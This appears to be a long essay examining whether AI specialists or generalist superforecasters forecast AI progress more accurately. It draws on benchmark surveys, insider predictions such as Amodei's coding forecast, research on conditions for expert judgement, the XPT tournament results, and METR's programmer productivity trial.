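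Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they had fitted their method mostly to models that predated reasoning models. They were right, but had too little data to correct for this. Their forecast shows that a technical forecasting model can predict some benchmarks about as well as a large, well-informed crowd, but it doesn't show that specialists have an edge, especially since many of the survey's respondents also worked in AI.

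### Insiders' own predictions

If specialist knowledge matters a lot, the people closest to the technology should have good forecasting records. One of them works at Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath and did the tests that determined the survey's FrontierMath result. In May 2025, he wrote that he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he later said that even 75% hadn't been an unreasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that solved nearly all of these would score about 75%. The result was 40.7%, almost exactly the survey's median forecast.

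He has named two mistakes behind his forecast, which was too high even though his inside knowledge had given him a detailed argument for it. He relied too much on the difficulty levels, which didn't match what was hard for AI systems, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also reacted too strongly to o3's sudden jump. The second mistake seems more important, because guessing would raise scores and the actual scores were lower than he forecast. The jump was also smaller than it looked, since o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's own tests but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's.

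The most discussed prediction by an insider comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said in March 2025 that a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) changed "the code" to "all the code produced", and its photo caption dropped "may".

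No one can grade the twelve-month statement as wrong, because "may" is compatible with almost any probability. Grading the six-month statement requires first deciding whose code Amodei meant.

If he meant code in general, he was almost certainly wrong. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of over 30 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The Complexity Science Hub, which led the research, dates that figure to the end of 2024, so the share would have had to triple in nine months to reach 90%. An industry survey quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* put the average AI-assisted share at 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. That figure rests on developers' own estimates, but it is far below 90%.

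A more generous reading treats the prediction as a claim about Anthropic alone. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about half of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase seven months after the prediction. He based this partly on private conversations. He thought the share might be close to 90% if one counted all useful code, including scripts that people run once and throw away, but most people wouldn't understand the claim that way. Anthropic's later figure supports his judgment that the prediction fell short. The company reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei spoke.

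Greenblatt interpreted "three to six months" as a probability of about 65% that AI would reach 90% within six months. That gives the prediction a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But the change was very fast. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who expected little change would have been much further off.

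Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judges Amodei's forecast more favorably. It argues that AI was probably generating over 90% of new code by March 2026, because people were using it to create programs that nobody would otherwise have written. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurement, and March 2026 was half a year after the forecast's six-month deadline.

Greenblatt has also corrected himself in the opposite direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check reliably to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks. After experimenting with models released by early 2026, he put the gap at around twenty times. He hadn't fully appreciated that easy checking lets companies train models on such tasks more effectively and also lets a model keep testing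 and fixing its own work. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The twentyfold gap is his own tentative estimate, so it doesn't settle whether his earlier forecast was wrong.

Individual cases like these can't show how accurate insiders are on average. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata collects and grades AI predictions every year and found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. One came from Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. But jessicata points out that people who expect dramatic change are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. A fair test needs experts and generalists to answer the same questions, as they did in the XPT.

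### How an insider's position can distort judgement

Amodei runs a company that sells coding tools and benefits when customers and investors expect rapid progress. Redwood Research's article argues that he also has an incentive to present his past predictions as correct. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei said that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff repeated the claim, Amodei said it held for many teams but "not uniformly", though journalists reported the stronger version.

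Founders of AI companies might forecast fast progress even if they had nothing to sell, because people who expect AI to improve quickly are more likely to found such companies. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders recognised the power of scaling before most people did. Being right when others were doubtful could make anyone slow to accept later doubts, but it is also some evidence of good judgement.

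Public commitments make it harder to change one's mind. A participant in a forecasting tournament can change 70% to 40% overnight, and the scoring rewards it, but a company that moves a published date has to explain itself to investors, employees and regulators. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt worried in 2025 that the company would be slow to admit it if this forecast began to look wrong.

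Insiders may also generalise from an unusual workplace. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Four months later, AI was still writing only "more than 80%" of the code at Anthropic as a whole. Anthropic's staff also have better access to its tools, and more reason to use them, than almost anyone else. Even within the company, people may overestimate the effect. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought AI had raised their output about fourfold, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

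Forecasters with inside knowledge of only one laboratory are at a particular disadvantage on questions about the best score by any company. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows several companies close together at the frontier. If four of them were equally likely to set the year's record, an employee of one would have no inside information about the winning model three times out of four.

### What is skill and what is access

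Knowing a test result privately is an advantage only until the company publishes it, as OpenAI did with o3's FrontierMath score. An employee who hears such news first every year could beat outsiders every year, which would look like lasting skill, but the advantage would end when the employee changed jobs. Comparing forecasts that insiders and outsiders make shortly after a major announcement would reduce this problem, since both groups would then know the most important recent facts.

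OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4 required both skill and inside information. Its researchers had to find a measure of performance that changed smoothly with compute, and they described the method in their report. But OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not make the forecast even if they copied the equation.

Pimpale and colleagues relied much more on skill, because their main inputs were public release dates and ratings. Software may be able to do some of this work. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the score histories of openly available models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling equation. If tools like this work on frontier models, a generalist could use one without knowing which equation to choose.

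Practical experience of getting good work out of models is harder to replace. Greenblatt built his own software around publicly available models and discovered how well AI could handle large, easily checked tasks. People can gain this kind of knowledge without working for an AI company, and it can reveal abilities before a benchmark does. But it goes out of date with each generation of models, as his estimate of a fourfold gap did.

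## The case that AI milestones lack the conditions for reliable judgement

Sceptics think that knowledge of AI goes out of date too quickly for anyone to forecast it well, including careful generalists and well-informed engineers. People develop good judgement when they can practise often, soon find out whether they were right, and work in conditions that stay much the same. Forecasters of AI milestones get few attempts, wait a long time for answers, and are predicting a process that keeps changing. The theory behind this view comes from psychologists who studied other professions, so applying it to AI takes some extrapolation.

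### Where experience produces skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why researchers who studied decisions had found little skill in experts, while those who studied thinking had found a lot. The first group had mostly tested people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second had mostly tested people with unchanging problems, such as physicists. Shanteau concluded that the tasks explained the different results. He found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some parts of their jobs and badly at others.

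Experts tended to do well when the thing they judged did not change, they repeated the task, they got feedback, and they could break the problem into parts. Benchmark forecasting has some of these advantages. Forecasters can consider a benchmark's easy and hard problems separately and plot earlier scores as a guide. But the models keep changing, and scores depend on what companies decide to train and release.

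Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for his admiring studies of firefighters and other experts. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skill. The first is a regular environment, where visible signs predict what happens next. There are probably signs that a burning building is about to collapse, whereas public information that predicted a share price would already have moved the price. The second is a good opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Skill is possible even when luck affects the outcome, as in poker, where players can't know the next card but learn with practice which bets are favourable.

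Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasting has practically no usable regularities, and they base this on Tetlock's first study. They seem to read too much into it. They describe the people who matched the specialists as untrained newspaper readers, although these were experts in other fields, and equal accuracy doesn't prove that the task is impossible. The Good Judgment Project found lasting skill on questions with shorter deadlines, which suggests that how far ahead people forecast matters at least as much as the subject.

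Feedback can mislead people even when they get plenty of it. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) distinguish the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. They call a learning environment "kind" if the two settings match, apart from random noise, and "wicked" if they differ systematically. Their opening example is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues and then predicted which of them would develop typhoid. He was always right, because he was spreading the disease with his hands, so more experience wouldn't have corrected his mistake. In another example, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores and so never finds out how the others would have performed, however many people the manager hires.

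AI milestones resemble the manager's problem. They usually concern scores that no model has reached, so forecasters must extrapolate beyond the results they have observed.

Weather forecasting is the usual example of a kind environment. Hogarth, quoted in the education blog post *Is teaching a wicked game*, describes a meteorologist who understands how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and gets accurate and timely feedback on her forecasts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task. But even meteorologists are better at some forecasts than others, and Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that they predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail. Someone forecasting AI progress might similarly be good at predicting next year's score on a familiar benchmark and poor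 at predicting a sudden jump.

Meteorologists also have better institutions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, contrast the many competing groups and decades of refinement behind weather models with the handful of people who model when human-level AI will arrive. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which RAND's researchers directed and checked.)

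### How AI questions differ from geopolitical ones

The table compares a daily rain forecast, the IARPA contest that the Good Judgment Project won, and the AI Digest survey for 2025. The survey had seven questions with numerical answers and four about OpenAI's risk ratings.

| Feature | Daily rain forecast | IARPA contest, 2011–15 | AI Digest survey for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 365 | About 125 | 11 |
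| Time to resolution | One day | Mostly less than a year | 11 to 13 months for year-end questions |
| Chances to update | A new forecast every day | Any day while a question was open | None |
| Independence | Neighbouring days are related | Many countries and topics | The same few models could raise all five benchmark scores |
| Stability of the process | Fixed physics, recurring seasons | Sudden crises, but past frequencies are hard to beat | METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about four |
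| Response to the target | None | Rare | Companies can train models to do well on a benchmark |

Volunteers in the first two seasons of the IARPA contest answered 121 questions on average. Someone who answered every question in the AI Digest survey would need eleven years to get that much feedback, and by then the earliest feedback would be about long-obsolete models. Survey respondents also couldn't revise their answers as new results came in. When Binksmith and colleagues checked progress in May 2025, the best OSWorld score had risen about halfway to the median forecast, but respondents couldn't update their forecasts in response.

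Long-range surveys provide even less practice. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. The researchers expected 20 of them within ten years, and Grace and colleagues hoped the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were. But each researcher answered for only a random selection of the milestones. At least 24 people judged each milestone, and if that minimum was typical, each researcher judged only about two, which is far too few to learn from or to show who forecasts well.

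The answers in the same survey also depended heavily on wording. When respondents were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Other respondents answered a very similar question, about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% for 122 years. People with a practised sense of how fast AI advances would presumably have given more consistent answers.

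The last row of the table concerns forecasts that can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI companies can aim for a benchmark score in the same way. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, but released a different version. A forecaster who correctly predicts a high score in such a case may learn something about companies' priorities but little about what their models can do.

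This responsiveness doesn't always make forecasting harder. Once every chipmaker was aiming at Moore's law, the trend probably became easier to predict. But the foreign governments whose behaviour volunteers forecast in the IARPA contest had no reason to care about the contest's questions, so the volunteers could study them without worrying that they would respond to the questions.

### What forecasters could learn from o3

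FrontierMath's early history shows how hard it can be to learn from a surprising AI result. When the AI Digest survey opened on 30 November 2024, the benchmark was weeks old and the best score was 2%. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced o3, and Binksmith and colleagues raised the best score listed in the survey to 24%.

Epoch AI reported that the median forecast was 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it. These errors must be in percentage points, which puts the median at roughly 11% before the announcement and 51% after it. A forecast 30% below the actual 40.7% in relative terms would have been about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median.

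The survey's overall median of 40% was nearly perfect, but it fell between the early and late forecasts, at a point that depended partly on how many people had answered before OpenAI announced o3. If the announcement had come two weeks earlier, more respondents would have known about it, and the median would probably have been less accurate.

Someone who had forecast 11% learned unusually quickly, within weeks, that their forecast was far too low, but not why. They could have concluded that new benchmarks are easier than they look, that reasoning models had sped up progress, or that OpenAI had unpublished results. Each explanation fits the jump from 2% to 24%, and each suggests a different forecast for the following year. Many later respondents seem to have expected more big jumps, and their forecasts were too high.

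"Be bolder next time" wasn't a reliable lesson for other benchmarks either. Bolder forecasts would have been more accurate on Cybench, where the survey median was 20 points too low, but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was 7 points too high. Using wider intervals on new benchmarks is a safer lesson. It would have improved many early respondents' scores on FrontierMath, although it wouldn't have helped them judge whether their forecasts were likely to be too high or too low.

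The feedback was also unclear. The 24% was Binksmith and colleagues' estimate of what o3 could score at an acceptable cost, and they marked it as unconfirmed. Epoch AI's tests later gave a lower score. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day of the announcement, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters therefore had some reason to wonder whether the score exaggerated o3's ability, and they had no quick way to check.

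Even the starting score could be wrong. The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know this at the time. The median forecast of 62% implied a rise of 27 points. If respondents had expected the same rise from 45%, the median would have been 72%, halving the error. A respondent who saw the final result of 82% and concluded that they had badly underestimated progress would have based that conclusion partly on a mistake in the question's background information.

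### When the trend changes

A trend may change after a forecaster has learned it correctly. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, reports that the update puts the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 models alone.

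A change in the doubling time has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose the best model can complete one-hour tasks. If its time horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach about 3.3 hours after one year and 11 hours after two. If it doubles every four months instead, it will reach 8 hours and then 64. A forecaster who had learned the old seven-month trend well would be too low by a factor of about six after two years. Their earlier success might also make them more confident in the old rate and slower to give it up.

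The change was difficult to recognise early. METR noted in its original report that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but it had only six data points, which a sensible forecaster could have dismissed as noise. Waiting for more data would have meant using the wrong rate for another year, yet reacting quickly to a few results is also risky, as the overshoot after o3 shows. Good forecasting practice is to update moderately in both cases, but following it doesn't help a forecaster identify which surprises will last.

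The new rate may not last. The post's author expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and attributes the recent gains to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets, they can no longer increase it so fast. A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun because, after o3, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower growth. Others thought measurement noise had inflated the newest results at the usual 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still put the doubling time at roughly four months in June 2026, which is some evidence against an early slowdown.

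More questions wouldn't fully solve this problem. With enough feedback, a forecaster can average out random errors, but as Hogarth and colleagues note, larger samples may not help when the past differs systematically from the future. For example, forecasters with a thousand resolved questions from 2021 to 2023 would have learned a lot about the rate of progress in those years, but that rate was about to change.

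### Which AI questions people can learn from

Grace and colleagues anticipated much of this argument. They replied that individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been quite regular. They saw similar regularity in AI's performance at games, image recognition and logic problems. Hogarth and colleagues also say a changing environment can still be kind if people can infer how it changes, as they do with the seasons. Progress that doubles at a steady rate meets this condition while the rate holds.

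Composite indices provide the best recent evidence of regularity. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so the oddities of any one benchmark, such as FrontierMath's guessable problems, matter less. The index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024 and has risen at a fairly even pace since then. Epoch AI estimated the rate at about 15 points a year from data up to December 2025, and about 14 from data up to September 2026. A forecaster who had learned the new rate by the end of 2025 could therefore have used it to forecast the index successfully for most of the following year.

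Forecasters can also get feedback more often than the annual AI Digest survey provides. Someone who wrote down predicted scores on five benchmarks before each of ten major model releases in a year would have 50 results instead of 11. They would learn less from these than from 50 unrelated questions, but much more than from one annual survey. Sarma and colleagues, who are generally cautious about AI forecasts, accept that many forecasters and platforms now have enough of a record to evaluate.

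Another weakness in the sceptics' use of Kahneman and Klein is that the two conditions are for skilled intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A benchmark forecaster can plot a graph, calculate a growth rate and list reasons why it might change. They may have learned to do this well on questions about elections or oil prices, as Tetlock and Mellers would expect. A lack of practice on AI questions makes gut feelings about AI untrustworthy, but it doesn't prevent careful reasoning about a trend.

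Still, a simple formula might do that work just as well. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas tend to beat people where regularities are weak, mainly because a formula always treats the same evidence the same way. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical predictions were better in 63, human judgement was better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. The forecasting model built by Pimpale and colleagues was likewise slightly more accurate than the survey's median forecast on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. But formulas also have trouble when trends change, and Kahneman and Klein recommend them only if conditions are unlikely to change. If the sceptics are right, neither AI researchers nor superforecasters should consistently beat a trend line, and people who do well one year should have little advantage the next.

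The case for learnable regularities is strongest for questions that look a year or less ahead and concern a composite index or an established benchmark that models have partly solved. Forecasters can see a trend, they get an answer fairly soon, and next year's question will be similar. But they may have only a few years to learn from a given benchmark. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. An annual question about MMLU would have given forecasters perhaps three useful results.

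The reply works less well for new benchmarks, such as FrontierMath in November 2024, which have no trend to extrapolate. It is also weak for questions about whether a company will declare that a risk threshold has been reached. OpenAI's models reached "Medium" for cybersecurity and for autonomy within a few months of the survey, so those two questions resolved "Yes" early. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, so respondents who had forecast its persuasion rating could no longer expect an answer. People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI have even less chance to learn from results, since nobody has yet seen such a forecast come true.

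## Whether professional background has predicted accuracy on AI questions

The best evidence on whether AI experts or superforecasters forecast AI more accurately comes from the XPT, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages, and could earn money for accuracy and for writing arguments that made others more accurate. They made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

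The Forecasting Research Institute's own accounts differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part in the XPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's 2025 announcement of the accuracy results lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The later count is probably right because it came with the scoring, but a difference of nine people in each group hardly matters for the results.

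### Near-equal accuracy across all subjects

Across the 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

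Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, around the 3rd percentile. This is by far the largest gap between groups in the results, but it reflects more than a difference in knowledge. The public answered a survey, while the participants spent months on the questions, discussed them in teams and had money at stake. Members of the public may also have had trouble with the probability scale. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. Effort and practice with probabilities probably explain a good part of the gap.

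As individuals, neither experts nor superforecasters beat the no-change rule or the trend rule. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On questions about unlikely events, a forecaster rarely beats the no-change rule, even with the correct probability. If an event has a 2% chance and the forecaster says 2%, the rule in effect assigns it 0%. When the event doesn't happen, the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0004. The forecaster scores better only in the 2% of cases where the event happens. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence that people lack skill on questions where a lot might change, which include most questions about AI benchmarks.

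Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing people by profession. Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, while the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. An organisation that wants better forecasts might therefore gain more from asking thirty people of either kind than from carefully choosing which kind to ask. But a median can't correct a mistake that most people share, and most XPT participants made the same mistake about AI.

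### The four AI outcomes

Participants forecast the best scores AI would reach by June 2025 on the benchmarks MMLU, MATH (competition problems for school students) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
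|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, and their average probability was about two and a half times as high. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so.

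The percentages in the first three rows are presumably the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, since a benchmark score can take many values and nobody would put 43.5% on one exact score. Well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% on this measure, because results would fall above their median as often as below it. Someone who expected perfect scores on every benchmark would get close to 100%, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts.

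On this reading, the experts did fairly well. The QuALITY result was only slightly above the middle of their range, and the MATH and MMLU results were at about the 79th and 75th percentiles. All three fell inside the range the experts had given an 80% chance. For the superforecasters, MATH and MMLU fell at about the 91st and 93rd percentiles, outside their own 80% range. So the experts were somewhat too cautious, and the superforecasters were both too cautious and overconfident.

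The Olympiad result surprised both experts and superforecasters. If it is treated as a yes-or-no question about gold by 2025, the experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95. Both scores are very poor, and they differ little. The experts' lead is much clearer in the logarithmic scores, which are −2.5 for the experts and −3.8 for the superforecasters.

The same pattern appears in forecasts of how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay on the tournament, cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. If the leak was right, spending had passed both medians more than a year before the deadline.

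The XPT forecasts may already have been too low when they became final. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, so some OpenAI staff knew the answer that XPT participants were debating. The XPT's experts apparently did not have access to this information.

The debate seems to have made the experts less accurate on this question. They began with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Participants who argued for low numbers said that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that the growth some people predicted was unsustainable, and that large companies were cutting costs. Such arguments are reasonable and often win in geopolitical forecasting. It is therefore hard to tell from the XPT's final figures what the experts believed before months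 of talking to superforecasters.

### How the experts could lead on AI and tie overall

The experts' lead on AI is compatible with the tie across all 38 questions, because a lead on a few questions can disappear in an average over many. For example, if the experts were 0.5 standard deviations more accurate on the four AI outcomes and 0.06 standard deviations less accurate on the other 34 questions, the two differences would cancel out almost exactly (4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and 34 × 0.06 = 2.04).

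Who counts as a "domain expert" also depends on the question. For AI questions, Hadshar counts only AI experts, which leaves out the tournament's specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and general existential risk. For climate questions, the domain experts are climate experts. The overall result therefore averages the performance of several professions, each on its own subject, and some of them did worse than the superforecasters.

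The superforecasters and the climate experts were both much too optimistic about two climate technologies, for example, and the experts were further off on both. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

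In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them look more accurate on AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate on green technology, which moved slowly. One explanation is that people go into a field because they believe in its potential and then keep hearing about promising prototypes, whereas superforecasters start from how rarely things change. If that fully explains the results, the AI experts' lead came from a general optimism that suited their field in those three years, and they would have been less accurate than the superforecasters on any benchmark where progress stalled.

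Alternatively, AI experts may have understood something specific, for example that larger models were improving predictably on tests like MMLU. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether experts could predict which benchmarks would rise quickly and which wouldn't. The four AI outcomes can't provide this test because all were surprises in the same direction, and four related outcomes are little evidence in any case.

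According to a passage from the tournament's original report, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, there was little or no separation between the groups' forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for 2030. This counts somewhat against the idea that the experts simply expected everything in AI to go faster. But scores can't exceed 100%, so people who disagreed about the speed of progress may still have expected similar scores by 2030. There was more room for disagreement in the groups' forecasts for 2025.

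Expecting fast progress was an advantage on the XPT's benchmarks, but it would have hurt accuracy on FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, and uses FrontierMath as its example. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, so forecasts well above it were too high.

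### Who the XPT's AI experts were

Few AI experts took part in the XPT. Hadshar reports forecasts of the date of advanced AI from 9 of them and from more than 30 superforecasters. Only 5 AI experts answered the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) exists, so their median is the answer of the one person in the middle. More may have answered the benchmark questions, but only 23 AI experts filled in the survey that followed the tournament, so the experts' figures in the table probably come from a couple of dozen people at most.

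The XPT's AI experts may not have been people who train models. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, with a third settling disagreements, so someone who wrote about AI risk or AI policy could qualify without having built an AI system. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most other superforecasters, thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. He "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". This is one person's impression, and he said he saw only a small fraction of the participants. But it is a serious problem for using the XPT to judge the value of technical knowledge, because people who could fit a scaling law were perhaps hardly represented.

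According to a passage of the report quoted by a reader in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement have long expected AI to become powerful soon. Some of the experts' lead on AI could therefore come from contact with people in the movement rather than from their expertise.

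Another reader puts the dropout rate at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Many superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but four months of forecasting is an unusual commitment for a working researcher. One participant recalled needing about 90 minutes for a single initial forecast about pandemics. The experts who stayed may have been less busy, more curious or more committed to the cause than those who left, and nobody knows how the experts who left would have scored.

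McCluskey's account also suggests why the superforecasters' estimates were too low. Many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. He could see why someone who followed AI through news headlines would think so, since people had been overstating it for 75 years. Tetlock and Mellers recommend asking how often similar predictions came true, but here that habit led the superforecasters to forecast too low, because they compared language models with a long series of technologies that hadn't worked.

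The superforecasters also converged as they talked. The spread of their estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. When forecasters converge, each extra person adds less independent information to the median. If they converge on a wrong assumption, the group will look confident but be wrong, which fits the narrow ranges on MATH and MMLU. Discussion mostly affected views within each group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views on the long-run threats.

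None of this shows that researchers who publish on machine learning would have done better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey in the same series as the one by Grace and colleagues, reports that its respondents are not known to have unusual forecasting skill, and that there are signs in this survey and earlier ones that they are inaccurate across the range of questions. It still argues that they are among the people best placed to make informed guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. That argument is sensible, but no accuracy scores support it.

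### Virologists, programmers and research ideas

Experts in a field that AI is entering may know little about AI. In a Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts said AI wouldn't match virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting before 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The experts presumably knew laboratory work well, but their careers in biology hadn't taught them how quickly language models were getting better at this kind of question.

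The mistake affected the rest of the study because the participants thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. If they had assumed that the dangerous capability was five years away, a reader who trusted their timeline would have planned for a current risk as if it were a future one.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, experts in economics predicted that AI would cut task times by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. The programmers predicted 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

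The economists' and machine-learning researchers' forecasts differed by one percentage point, and both were wrong by nearly 60 points. Neither the economists' knowledge of productivity nor the researchers' knowledge of models helped. The programmers did a little better, perhaps because they knew their own projects, but they also expected AI to speed up their work when it slowed them down. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, a mistake that would make it hard to learn from the experience.

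METR's follow-up results with newer tools, reported in February 2026, were less favourable to sceptics about AI. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. The estimates of time saved are therefore probably too low. The original forecasts were still wrong about the tools of early 2025, but forecasters who expected a speed-up may have been wrong mainly about its timing.

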